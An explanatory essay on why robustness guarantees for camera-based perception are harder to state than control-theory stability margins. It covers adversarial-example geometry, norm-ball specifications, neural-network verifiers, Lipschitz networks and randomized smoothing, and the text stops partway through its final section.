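# Why it is hard to state a stability margin over all camera images

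## What "stable for disturbances within 1 newton" says

Control engineers make machines hold a temperature, a heading or a position. A sensor measures how far the machine is from its target, and a controller, usually a small computer, works out a correction. A disturbance is anything that pushes the machine off target, such as a gust against an aircraft or a cable dragging on a robot arm. A stability margin is the largest disturbance, in a stated unit, under which engineers can guarantee that the machine keeps behaving acceptably.

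Many machines now take their measurements from a camera. Software turns each image into a label ("pedestrian") or a position ("mug, 40 cm ahead"), and the controller acts on the result. Noise, fog, a knocked camera or an attacker can change the image, and any such change is called a perturbation. No stability margin over all camera images is as plain as a limit on the force of a push. One possible reason is that an image contains far too many numbers to test in every combination. Another is that it is hard to say which changed images the guarantee should cover. These difficulties are easy to confuse, so it helps to first examine each part of a guarantee that works.

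### The parts of the sentence

"Stable for disturbances within 1 newton" is an example of how control engineers talk, not a quotation from a standard. The claim has six parts. The first is the quantity, which is force. The second is the place where the force enters the system, such as the joint of an arm. The third is a norm, a rule that assigns one size to a whole history of pushes. The natural norm here is the largest force reached at any moment, in either direction. The fourth is the unit, the newton, which is about the weight of a 100 g object, and the fifth is the limit, 1. The sixth is an acceptable outcome, which the word "stable" leaves vague.

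The choice of norm matters because it determines which disturbances count as large. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) lists several norms, including the peak of a signal, the integral of its absolute value, and the square root of its energy. A hammer tap of 100 N lasting a thousandth of a second has a much larger peak than a 1 N push lasting all day, but a much smaller integral. According to the book, the right norm depends on the application.

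A linear system, in which doubling the push doubles the motion, has no threshold force for stability. If it is stable in the textbook sense, every bounded push produces a bounded motion, whether the bound is 1 N or 1,000 N. So the 1 newton limit is meaningful only after someone has decided how much motion is too much.

Textbooks also use "margin" for how far a machine can differ from the engineer's model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the machine's response can differ, and the phase margin is a similar allowance for lag. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe these as safety factors against an imperfect model, typically 6 dB (a factor of two) and 45 degrees. They also give an example of a loop that has a 45-degree phase margin and a comfortable gain margin, but that a small simultaneous change in gain and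 phase can destabilise. The 1-newton sentence is about an outside push and takes the model as given, but the same limitation applies, because a margin holds only for the kind of change in its definition.

### An arm reaching for a mug

Suppose a robot arm has to hold its gripper beside a mug. To keep the sums short, treat the joint as a 2 kg mass moving along one line. The controller pulls it towards its target like a spring of stiffness 200 N/m and resists its motion like a damper of 40 N s/m. If x is the distance from the target in metres and F the disturbing force in newtons, then

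2x″ + 40x′ + 200x = F(t)

This is critical damping, the least damping at which the mass returns to its target without swinging past it. A short, sharp tap of one newton-second produces the motion

g(τ) = (τ/2) e^(−10τ)

which engineers call the impulse response. It rises for a tenth of a second, dies away, and is never negative.

Because the system is linear, any force history amounts to a long series of small taps, and the displacement is the sum of what remains of each:

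x(t) = ∫ g(τ) F(t − τ) dτ

If the force never exceeds 1 N in size, the displacement cannot exceed the integral of |g|. Doyle and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds by constructing the worst force, which at each past moment has the same sign as the impulse response. In this arm that sign is always positive, so the worst force is a constant push. The integral is 1/200 of a metre, or 5 mm, which is also how far a 200 N/m spring deflects under a steady force of 1 N. Briat (2017), in *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays*, states the general rule that when the impulse response is never negative, the worst-case gain equals the gain for a constant input.

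So, starting from rest, any force that stays within 1 N moves the joint at most 5 mm. If the gripper has 20 mm of clearance before it hits the mug, the margin is 20/5 = 4 N, and the claim of stability within 1 newton is true.

This margin depends heavily on the damping. If the damping is reduced to 4 N s/m, the joint swings back and forth after each tap, so the impulse response changes sign. Under a constant 1-newton push, the joint still settles at 5 mm, after overshooting to just under 9 mm. But a force of the same size that reverses about every 0.32 seconds, in step with the swing, can drive the joint to about 32 mm. The margin falls to roughly 0.6 N, which makes the 1-newton statement false, but an engineer who tested only with steady pushes would not notice the problem.

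A margin also implies nothing about disturbances that exceed it. The 100 N hammer tap, which lasts a thousandth of a second, has 25 times the permitted peak force but moves the well-damped joint less than 2 mm.

The size of the set that the guarantee covers matters most for the comparison with images. A force that varies over time has a value at every instant, so the set of possible forces has infinitely many dimensions. Even a recording at 1,000 samples a second contains 60,000 numbers after a minute, and each could be anything between −4 and 4. Nobody tests all these combinations. Because the system is linear, a single integral gives the worst case, which bounds all the others. High dimension alone therefore does not rule out a simple guarantee.

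### Putting a camera in the loop

So far we have assumed that the mug's position is given, but in practice the robot has to estimate it. In *Robust Control with Perception in the Loop*, Tedrake (2019) presents a robot that picks up unfamiliar mugs and places them on a rack, using a neural network to interpret the camera images. He lists how to specify the task as one of the open problems, and under it he asks, "Over what set of environments?"

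A digital image is a list of numbers. In a Stanford lecture on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an 800 × 600 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. That image has 1.44 million numbers, so we can treat it as a single point, or vector, in a space with 1.44 million dimensions.

An image classifier maps this list to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "mug" or "bowl". A pose estimator maps the same list to six numbers, three for the position of an object or the camera and three for its orientation (roll, pitch and yaw). The perception error is the difference between the estimate and the true value.

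If the camera is mounted on the arm's wrist, the system forms a closed loop, because its actions change the next image. A push on the joint moves the camera, which changes the image, then the estimate, and then the command the controller sends to the motor. Even the harmless 5 mm displacement matters here, since all the pixels change when the camera moves, as Li and colleagues remind their students. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems (2025)* distinguishes two kinds of proof. Open-loop verification covers only the network's inputs and outputs, while closed-loop verification covers the whole trajectory. Closed-loop verification is difficult because cameras lack analytical models. A short equation can relate a force to a displacement, but none relates the state of a kitchen to the pixels.

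The perturbation also enters the loop at a different place. In the loop that Doyle and colleagues draw, sensor noise is added to the measured output, so if the output is a position in millimetres, the noise is in millimetres too. Fog or glare enters earlier, by changing the pixel values, and produces an error in millimetres only after the estimator has processed the image. How much of that error the arm can tolerate is a separate calculation.

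The standard way to write a guarantee for a network is a robustness specification, a statement of the form "for every image in this set, the output is acceptable". The set is called the admissible set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that compute bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs without trying them one by one. Each problem consists of a network, a pre-condition on its input, a post-condition on its output and a time limit. In the paper's example, the network classifies handwritten digits, and the pre-condition admits everything within a threshold ε of one given image (a norm ball). In practice, the problem file describes a counterexample, such as an image in the set that receives some other label, and a verifier's proof that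 none exists is called a certificate.

Written next to each other, the guarantees for the arm and for the classifier f look alike:

- for every force F whose peak is at most 4 N, the displacement stays within 20 mm;
- for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The logical form therefore already exists, and the notation is reasonably expressive. The version the contest introduced in 2026 allows nonlinear constraints and several networks in one specification, but its users still have to decide what belongs in the pre-condition.

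They can also choose a quantity other than pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) requires the estimation error to stay below a fixed bound for every camera pose in a bounded region, where a pose is six physical numbers. The object must be flat and of known shape, such as a traffic sign, and must stay fully in view. The real image must also differ from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. A mug on a crowded draining board would not meet these conditions, because it isn't flat.

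Beyer (2015), in *Machine learning in the wild*, interviewed Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley researcher who works on both control and machine learning, about why the two fields treat uncertainty differently. Recht's example from control is aircraft design, where engineers could build an elaborate model of the air but usually treat turbulence as a "black-box" disturbance and design the aircraft to stay up as long as the disturbance is not too extreme. His example from machine learning is a car that must decide whether there is a human in front of it. The designer might start with 15 million images labeled "human" or "not human" and build the model from them rather than from physical principles about how people appear in a scene.

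In fairness to the engineers, I think the black box works because they need to know so little about what is inside it.

Any disturbance from the air acts on the aircraft as a force, and the laws of mechanics determine what a force of a given size can do. No comparable law relates a change in the pixels to a change in the answer to "is that a person?"

Recht adds that machine learning usually treats errors as random, while control looks for the worst case. If twenty numbers, each +1 or −1, are added together, the worst case is a total of 20. If a coin decides each sign, the total is more often around five in size, and it reaches 20 about once in a million attempts. A classifier's accuracy on a test collection describes the random case, while the 5 mm bound describes the worst case. Recht is not enthusiastic about formal guarantees either. In a blog post on optimal control, he credits real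 robustness to engineering expertise and to years of simulation and pilot programmes. His caution is fair for the arm too, because its 4 N margin is proved for an equation and is only as reliable as that equation.

### Five requirements

The 1-newton sentence is useful because it meets five requirements, and a margin for camera images would have to meet them too.

*Coverage* means that the set contains the disturbances that will occur. An engineer can list what is likely to touch the arm, measure the forces, and set the limit above them. Doyle and colleagues say a model should at least "cover the data", but concede that it can't cover everything the real system could ever produce. They think engineers can bound the amplitudes of gusts and waves with some confidence, and the same goes for the force from a dragging cable.

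The set excludes forces that cannot happen. A limit of 4 N excludes a person leaning on the arm with their full weight, which no controller of this stiffness could resist. The set still contains some unrealistic forces, such as those that reverse a million times a second, which nothing in a kitchen produces. With critical damping, including them does no harm, because the worst force in the set is a steady push, which is realistic. In the lightly damped arm, the worst force is one that alternates in time with the arm's swing, so the engineer would have to ask whether anything could produce it.

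The right output is known for every disturbance within 1 newton. Whatever the force, the gripper should stay within 20 mm of the same target, because pushing the arm does not change where the gripper should be. Changing an image, however, can change the right output. If enough pixels change, the picture may show a mug in another place, or no mug.

The size of the set has a *meaningful scale* because it is measured in a unit that people understand. A buyer who doesn't know what an impulse response is can picture 4 N as the weight of about 400 g and judge whether that is enough for their kitchen.

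The claim is checkable, meaning that someone can prove or test it. The proof for the arm takes one integral. NIST, the US standards institute, has published preliminary methods for testing how force-controlled robots handle disturbances. Testing the arm takes little equipment because its worst case is a constant push. A tester can run a cord from the gripper over a pulley, hang 400 g from it, and measure whether the joint moves more than 20 mm.

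## How large the space of camera images is, and what its size makes difficult

A one-megapixel colour image contains 3 million numbers, each stored in 8 bits and so limited to 256 levels. The number of different images is therefore

256^3,000,000 ≈ 10^7,200,000

or a 1 followed by about 7.2 million zeros. A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10^26 of them. Lowering the resolution helps less than one might hope. A grey image of 8 × 16 pixels, which is barely a picture at all, still has about 10^308 versions.

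### Why grids and samples fail

A common way to check a function over a continuous range is to divide the range into cells and check each one. The coarsest useful grid for an image splits every value into a dark half and a bright half. For 3 million values, this grid has 2^3,000,000 cells, or about 10^903,000.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The aircraft's state is described by two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The network's input is an image of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. With ten intervals per number, a grid over the state has 100 cells and a grid over the image has 10^128. They therefore replaced the pixels with a few inputs to an image generator. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop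 Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, also avoided a grid over the pixels. They used 101 points along each of three state variables, about a million in total, and rendered the view at each point with a flight simulator. Each view had 216,000 values, so a pixel grid with 101 points per value would have needed about 10^433,000 points.

Random sampling avoids the grid, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If a classifier makes no mistakes on N independent test images, its error rate on images from that source is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Choosing the source is difficult, because images drawn evenly from the whole space are coloured static. The sky usually makes the top half of an outdoor photograph brighter than the bottom half. The chance that a random one-megapixel image has a top half brighter on average by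 even 1% of the scale is less than 1 in 10^197.

Sampling from a realistic source solves that problem, but a low error rate does not rule out errors close to almost every sample. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (usually cited as "Adversarial Spheres"). They trained a network to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack, which starts from a correctly labelled point and moves step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. It found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Researchers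 call such nearby mistakes adversarial examples.

### Random noise and the worst direction

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a short derivation of the contrast between random and worst-case changes. Pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared differences (the Euclidean distance). Gaussian noise of size s adds to each value an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. For an image with n values, the total length of the noise is close to s√n. If s = 0.1, which is visible grain of about 25 levels, and n = 3 million, the length is about 173.

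Now suppose that a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong, and that the boundary lies at distance d from the clean photograph. Let w be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. Noise z causes an error when its component in that direction, w·z, exceeds d. This component is a weighted sum of independent bell-curve variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is again s. The number of dimensions has dropped out. If m is the fraction of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong, then

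m = 1 − Φ(d/s), so d = s Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. For m = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and d is about 0.23.

So random noise of length 173 leaves the label correct 99 times in 100, while a step of length 0.23 straight towards the boundary reaches an error. The noise is about 745 times longer than the step. In three dimensions, noise of the same size per coordinate would be only 0.17 long, shorter than the step. The sums of +1s and −1s in the previous section behave in the same way, since three million terms can add up to 3 million but typically reach about 1,700.

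A step of 0.23 is very small for an image of this size. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about a thirtieth of one level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would round that change away. If the boundary depends equally on every value, an attacker restricted to whole levels could cross it by changing about 100,000 of the 3 million values by one level each, and nobody would see the difference.

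Real boundaries are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers errors of any shape. Take any region that contains a fraction m of the noisy images, and add every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged region contains at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/s) of the noisy images, and a region with a flat boundary grows the least. Setting this fraction to one half gives the result:

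median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ s Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

The right-hand side is the same 0.23 as before, whatever the dimension and whatever the classifier.

The theorem applies to noisy images, and the clean photograph could be much further from an error. For example, a classifier that is wrong only on images more than 173.4 away from the photograph would misclassify about 1% of noisy images. A typical noisy image would be about 0.16 from an error, but the photograph would be 173.4 from the nearest one. Ford and colleagues therefore measured actual networks on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, ten classes) and ImageNet (much larger images, 1,000 classes). For most clean photographs, the nearest error they could find was at about the distance predicted by the flat boundary. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature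 poodle". The flat formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include attacked ones. That network's errors were further away than predicted.

The theorem also implies that, with s = 0.1, the median noisy image can be at least 1 away from an error only if the error rate under noise is below 10^−23, which is too low for any test to measure. Even a change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by well under one level.

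### The case that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar bound for their spheres in n dimensions. If a classifier gets a fraction m of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, that distance is about 0.10. The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and errors are avoidable on this data. A network with a form suited to spheres learned the task perfectly when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the same spheres that is near-perfect even under attack.

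Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make a stronger argument that applies even to a classifier with no errors on its own data. It has three premises:

- Images are points in a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. Each class of images spreads over the cube, and its probability density is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread.
- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, including all the static, and the class in question receives at most half the volume.
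- A change counts as small if its Euclidean length is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, √n.

The rest is geometry. The points with some other label fill at least half the cube. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly everything is close to any set that large, and the part that is further than ε away has a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). The class can place at most U times that much probability there. A random image from the class therefore either gets the wrong label already or is within ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

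1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The exponent here is from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original statement. If a class spreads evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and for ε = 1 the probability is above 98%. In 3 million dimensions the cube's diagonal is about 1,732, so a step of length 1 is tiny by comparison.

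The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. Suppose the images of a class kept each value within half of its range, which is a very mild restriction. U would then be at least 2^3,000,000, and the formula would give a negative number, which provides no information, until ε reached about 813. That is almost half the diagonal, too large to count as a small change. Photographs are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

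Shafahi and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They take MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels, and enlarge each image by replacing every pixel with a block of identical ones. They prove that doubling an image's width doubles the size of the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, measured as the length of a vector of pixel values. The image's own length doubles too, so the classifier is no easier to fool. They also compare digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool. They conclude that the main cause is the data distribution rather than dimension.

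Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that their theorem carries over to real images. They constructed an artificial region that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times further away than the network's.

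The premise about labels also doesn't hold for a classifier that can answer "don't know", because it needn't assign the static to any class. However, an attacker could then push good images into the "don't know" region. More recent theory deals with particular networks rather than arbitrary classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometry to a standard type of image network, but with random weights, so the result does not transfer directly to trained networks.

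### How many dimensions photographs occupy

The intrinsic dimension of a collection of images is the number of variables needed to describe how they vary. A film of a rigid mug turning on a table has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many pixels the camera has, because one angle determines each frame. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports that common image collections have low intrinsic dimensions. In its experiments, the number of examples a classifier needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension, and the number of pixels had little effect on how accurately it classified new images.

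In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compare the dimension of photographs with that of the images a network recognises. To sample the second set, they started from random static and adjusted it until the network gave it a chosen label with more than 90% confidence. They estimated dimension first by counting the directions in which the images vary substantially, and then from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had about 10 dimensions by the first method and 20 by the second. The images that a standard network confidently put in the class had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions by the first method, and most looked like static. The pattern was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Images that matched a string of random letters had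 about as many dimensions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

They also tested 18 networks of varying robustness. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its confident images occupied, down to about 250 for the most robust. This correlation does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The nearest-neighbour method also underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous. Salvatore and colleagues point this out for the networks' images, but it should also apply to the estimate of 20 dimensions for the photographs.

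The comparison between people and networks is also less even than it looks, because the low figure describes photographs that somebody took, while the high one describes everything the network accepts. People can still recognise a cat through faint static, which can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images they would call a cat is not 20-dimensional either. The images that a stability margin has to cover are not limited to 20 dimensions, because every camera adds some noise to every pixel.

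Low dimension weakens the argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies almost entirely inside a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on photographs of seeds and food and on pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of a box just large enough to hold all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. At 96 × 96 pixels, the average box for a class of seeds filled about 10^−35,000 of the cube. With densities that high, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a negative probability for any change of the size that attacks use.

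These boxes are probably too small. The method needs about 30,000 images per class, and the researchers had to make the seed images from 300 originals by flipping, rotating, cropping and so on. But the formula would become informative again only if the boxes were wrong by an enormous factor. Whether the classes are far enough apart is a separate question, which the researchers consider generally intractable for real images.

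The networks did get easier to fool as the images grew in the second half of the study. The researchers trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and measured the change needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained network on the seeds, the mean squared change per value fell from 2.4 × 10^−4 at the smallest size to 4.3 × 10^−5 at the largest. The researchers did not determine whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

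Much of the fragility seems to come from the networks that ordinary training produces, since extra pixels don't force a classifier to be fragile. For example, a classifier for 256 × 256 images can average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64 × 64 images. Averaging loses fine detail, but it never increases the mean squared change. Fooling this combination therefore takes at least as large a change per value as fooling the small classifier, even though the combination has 16 times as many inputs.

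### A large set with a short description

The number of dimensions explains why nobody can check images one by one or cell by cell, and why a good score on random noise reveals little about the worst case. It also adds to the computation a proof needs, but only in combination with the shape of the network's response. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 3 million values by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its exact margin is the gap between the total and the threshold, divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A laptop can compute that in a fraction of a second. The robot arm was also easy because its response is linear, even though its forces have infinitely many dimensions. A neural network's response bends in a great many places, and Ford and colleagues note that finding its nearest error exactly is NP-hard, meaning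 that with every known method the work can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.

The promise is still easy to write down. "Every image that differs from this photograph by at most one level in each value" completely describes an admissible set using one photograph and one number, although the set contains up to 3^3,000,000 images, or about 10^1,430,000.

Such a description may not pick out the right images. Katz and colleagues list this as a separate obstacle from the number of cells. An engineer can easily give a range for the aircraft's position and heading, but the matching inputs would be all the images "in pixel space that look like a runway". Chakraborty and Bansal similarly note that not every array of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers is a valid picture of the real world. A faster computer would help with the search, but engineers would still need a definition of a runway in terms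 of pixels.

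## Measuring the distance between two images

The norm ball from the classifier's specification can be defined without describing what a runway looks like, because it requires only a labelled photograph and a distance. The limit on the distance corresponds to the 1 newton, and the rule for measuring distance to the peak force.

There are two common rules for measuring the distance between two images. Let δ be the list of differences between the images, one for each of the n pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

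- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is the length from the previous section.

On a one-megapixel colour photograph, the two norms rank a pair of harmless changes in opposite orders:

| Change | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from white to black | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| Every value becomes brighter by 0.1 | 0.1 | 173 |

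The black pixel changes three values by 1 each, so the Euclidean distance is √3, or about 1.7. The brightening changes 3 million values by 0.1 each, so the distance is about 173. The hammer tap and the all-day push differed in the same way, and the choice of norm there depended on the application. The application helps little here, because neither change matters to anyone looking for a mug.

A certificate in one norm also guarantees little in the other. The largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around this photograph has a radius of 1/1,732, or about a seventh of one brightness level.

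### Proving that a ball is safe

A tiny network is enough to show how a verifier works. Its input is two pixel values, a and b. Its two neurons are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 0.9)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1.0)

score = h₁ − 1.5h₂ + 0.2

A positive score means "mug". The image with both pixels at 0.5 has a score of 0.3. The verifier has to show that the score stays positive for every image within 0.1 of this one in the maximum norm.

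Interval propagation computes bounds on the values at each step from the bounds at the previous step. Each of the two pixels lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, h₁ between 0 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the score is 0 − 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no image produces both at once.

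Linear bound propagation keeps the connection between the neurons. Write t for a + b. The output h₁ is never below t − 0.9. The output h₂ is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range, which is 0.5(t − 0.8). Therefore

score ≥ (t − 0.9) − 0.75(t − 0.8) + 0.2 = 0.25t − 0.1

Since t is at least 0.8, the score is at least 0.1, and the verifier can issue a certificate.

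If the radius grows to 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.1, so it can't show that the ball is safe. An exact search still can, by checking each on-off pattern of the neurons separately. With both neurons off, the score is 0.2. With only h₁ on, it lies between 0.2 and 0.3. With both on, it is 0.8 − 0.5t, which falls to 0.1 at t = 1.4. No image turns on h₂ alone. The lowest score is therefore 0.1, so the larger ball is safe too. The score reaches zero only when both pixels are 0.8, so the exact margin is 0.3.

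The number of on/off patterns grows from four for two neurons to about 10^30 for a hundred. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made the search practical for some small images. They represent each neuron's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1, and use a standard optimisation program to look for an image in the ball that gets the wrong label. Allowing values in between makes the problem linear, which is easier to solve but gives a looser bound. Much of their speed comes from first proving that most neurons cannot switch anywhere in the ball, so those neurons need no variable.

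Their program handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of MNIST digits and a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none within that radius. In *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019), the mathematician Matthias Hein said that such proofs matter because almost all the traditional defences "could be broken again".

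### Networks with a known gain, and voting under noise

Exact search is too slow for large networks, so some researchers build the network in a way that makes its worst-case gain known in advance. The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much any change can grow between input and output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for the Euclidean norm:

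radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

This is the same division as for the robot arm, where dividing 20 mm of clearance by 5 mm per newton gave 4 N. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. A wide gap between the scores means little unless L is known to be small. Brau and colleagues plot an example for one CIFAR-10 photograph, in which an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2 that disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled L has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

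Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p under the noise, and all the other labels together have the rest, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This has the same form as the flat-boundary formula in the previous section, but here it is a guarantee that applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58.

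A program can only estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, p is above 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 0.80 for σ = 0.25. This explains why, in the MNIST results of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), plain smoothing with that σ certified 69% of the digits at radius 0.75 but none at radius 1. Doubling σ raised the share certified at radius 1 to 70.6%.

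More noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this method for ImageNet.

Smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), so most researchers test it on at most 1,000 images. It also has a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying an image that has an adversarial example nearby.

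### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for the Euclidean norm, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The certified figures below come from Hu and colleagues, who scaled a Lipschitz network up to 2 billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. The attacked figure comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. It counts the images that a standard set of attacks failed to break and does not guarantee that untried attacks would also fail.

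| Images | Norm and radius | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Euclidean, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% certified |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Euclidean, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% certified |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Euclidean, 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% certified |
| ImageNet, usually 224 × 224 | Euclidean, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% certified |
| ImageNet, usually 224 × 224 | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% certified |
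| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Maximum, 0.031 | 93.7% | 73.7% after attack |

Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still give 74% as the best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These balls are very small. A Euclidean change of 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each value by about two-thirds of one level. A change of 1, spread the same way over a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by about the same amount. Turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of 1.73, which is outside every Euclidean ball in the table. The maximum-norm ball lets each value change by up to eight levels, but the harmless brightening by 0.1 changes values by about 25 levels.

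Larger networks and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of hundreds of training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

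Bugs can also make certificates wrong. A proof assumes that pixel values and weights are exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Some programs estimate the Lipschitz constant by a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

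### Too small for a shadow, too large for a proof

Ordinary camera use produces much larger changes. Suppose the left half of a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph shows a black door and the right half a white wall. If the camera turns enough to move the edge between them one pixel to the right, 1,000 pixels turn from white to black. That change measures 1.0 in the maximum norm and 55 in the Euclidean norm. A shadow that darkens a quarter of a photograph from 0.8 to 0.4 measures 0.4 and 346 in the same two norms, and nightfall that lowers every value from 0.5 to 0.05 measures 0.45 and 779.

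Making the ball large enough to include such changes leads to a contradiction. Averaging a photograph of a mug and one of a bowl value by value gives an image in which no value differs from either original by more than 0.5. This image is therefore inside the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around each photograph, and a classifier certified on both balls would have to label it both "mug" and "bowl". No classifier can be certified on both. The one-pixel turn of the camera needs a radius of 1.0, which is twice as large.

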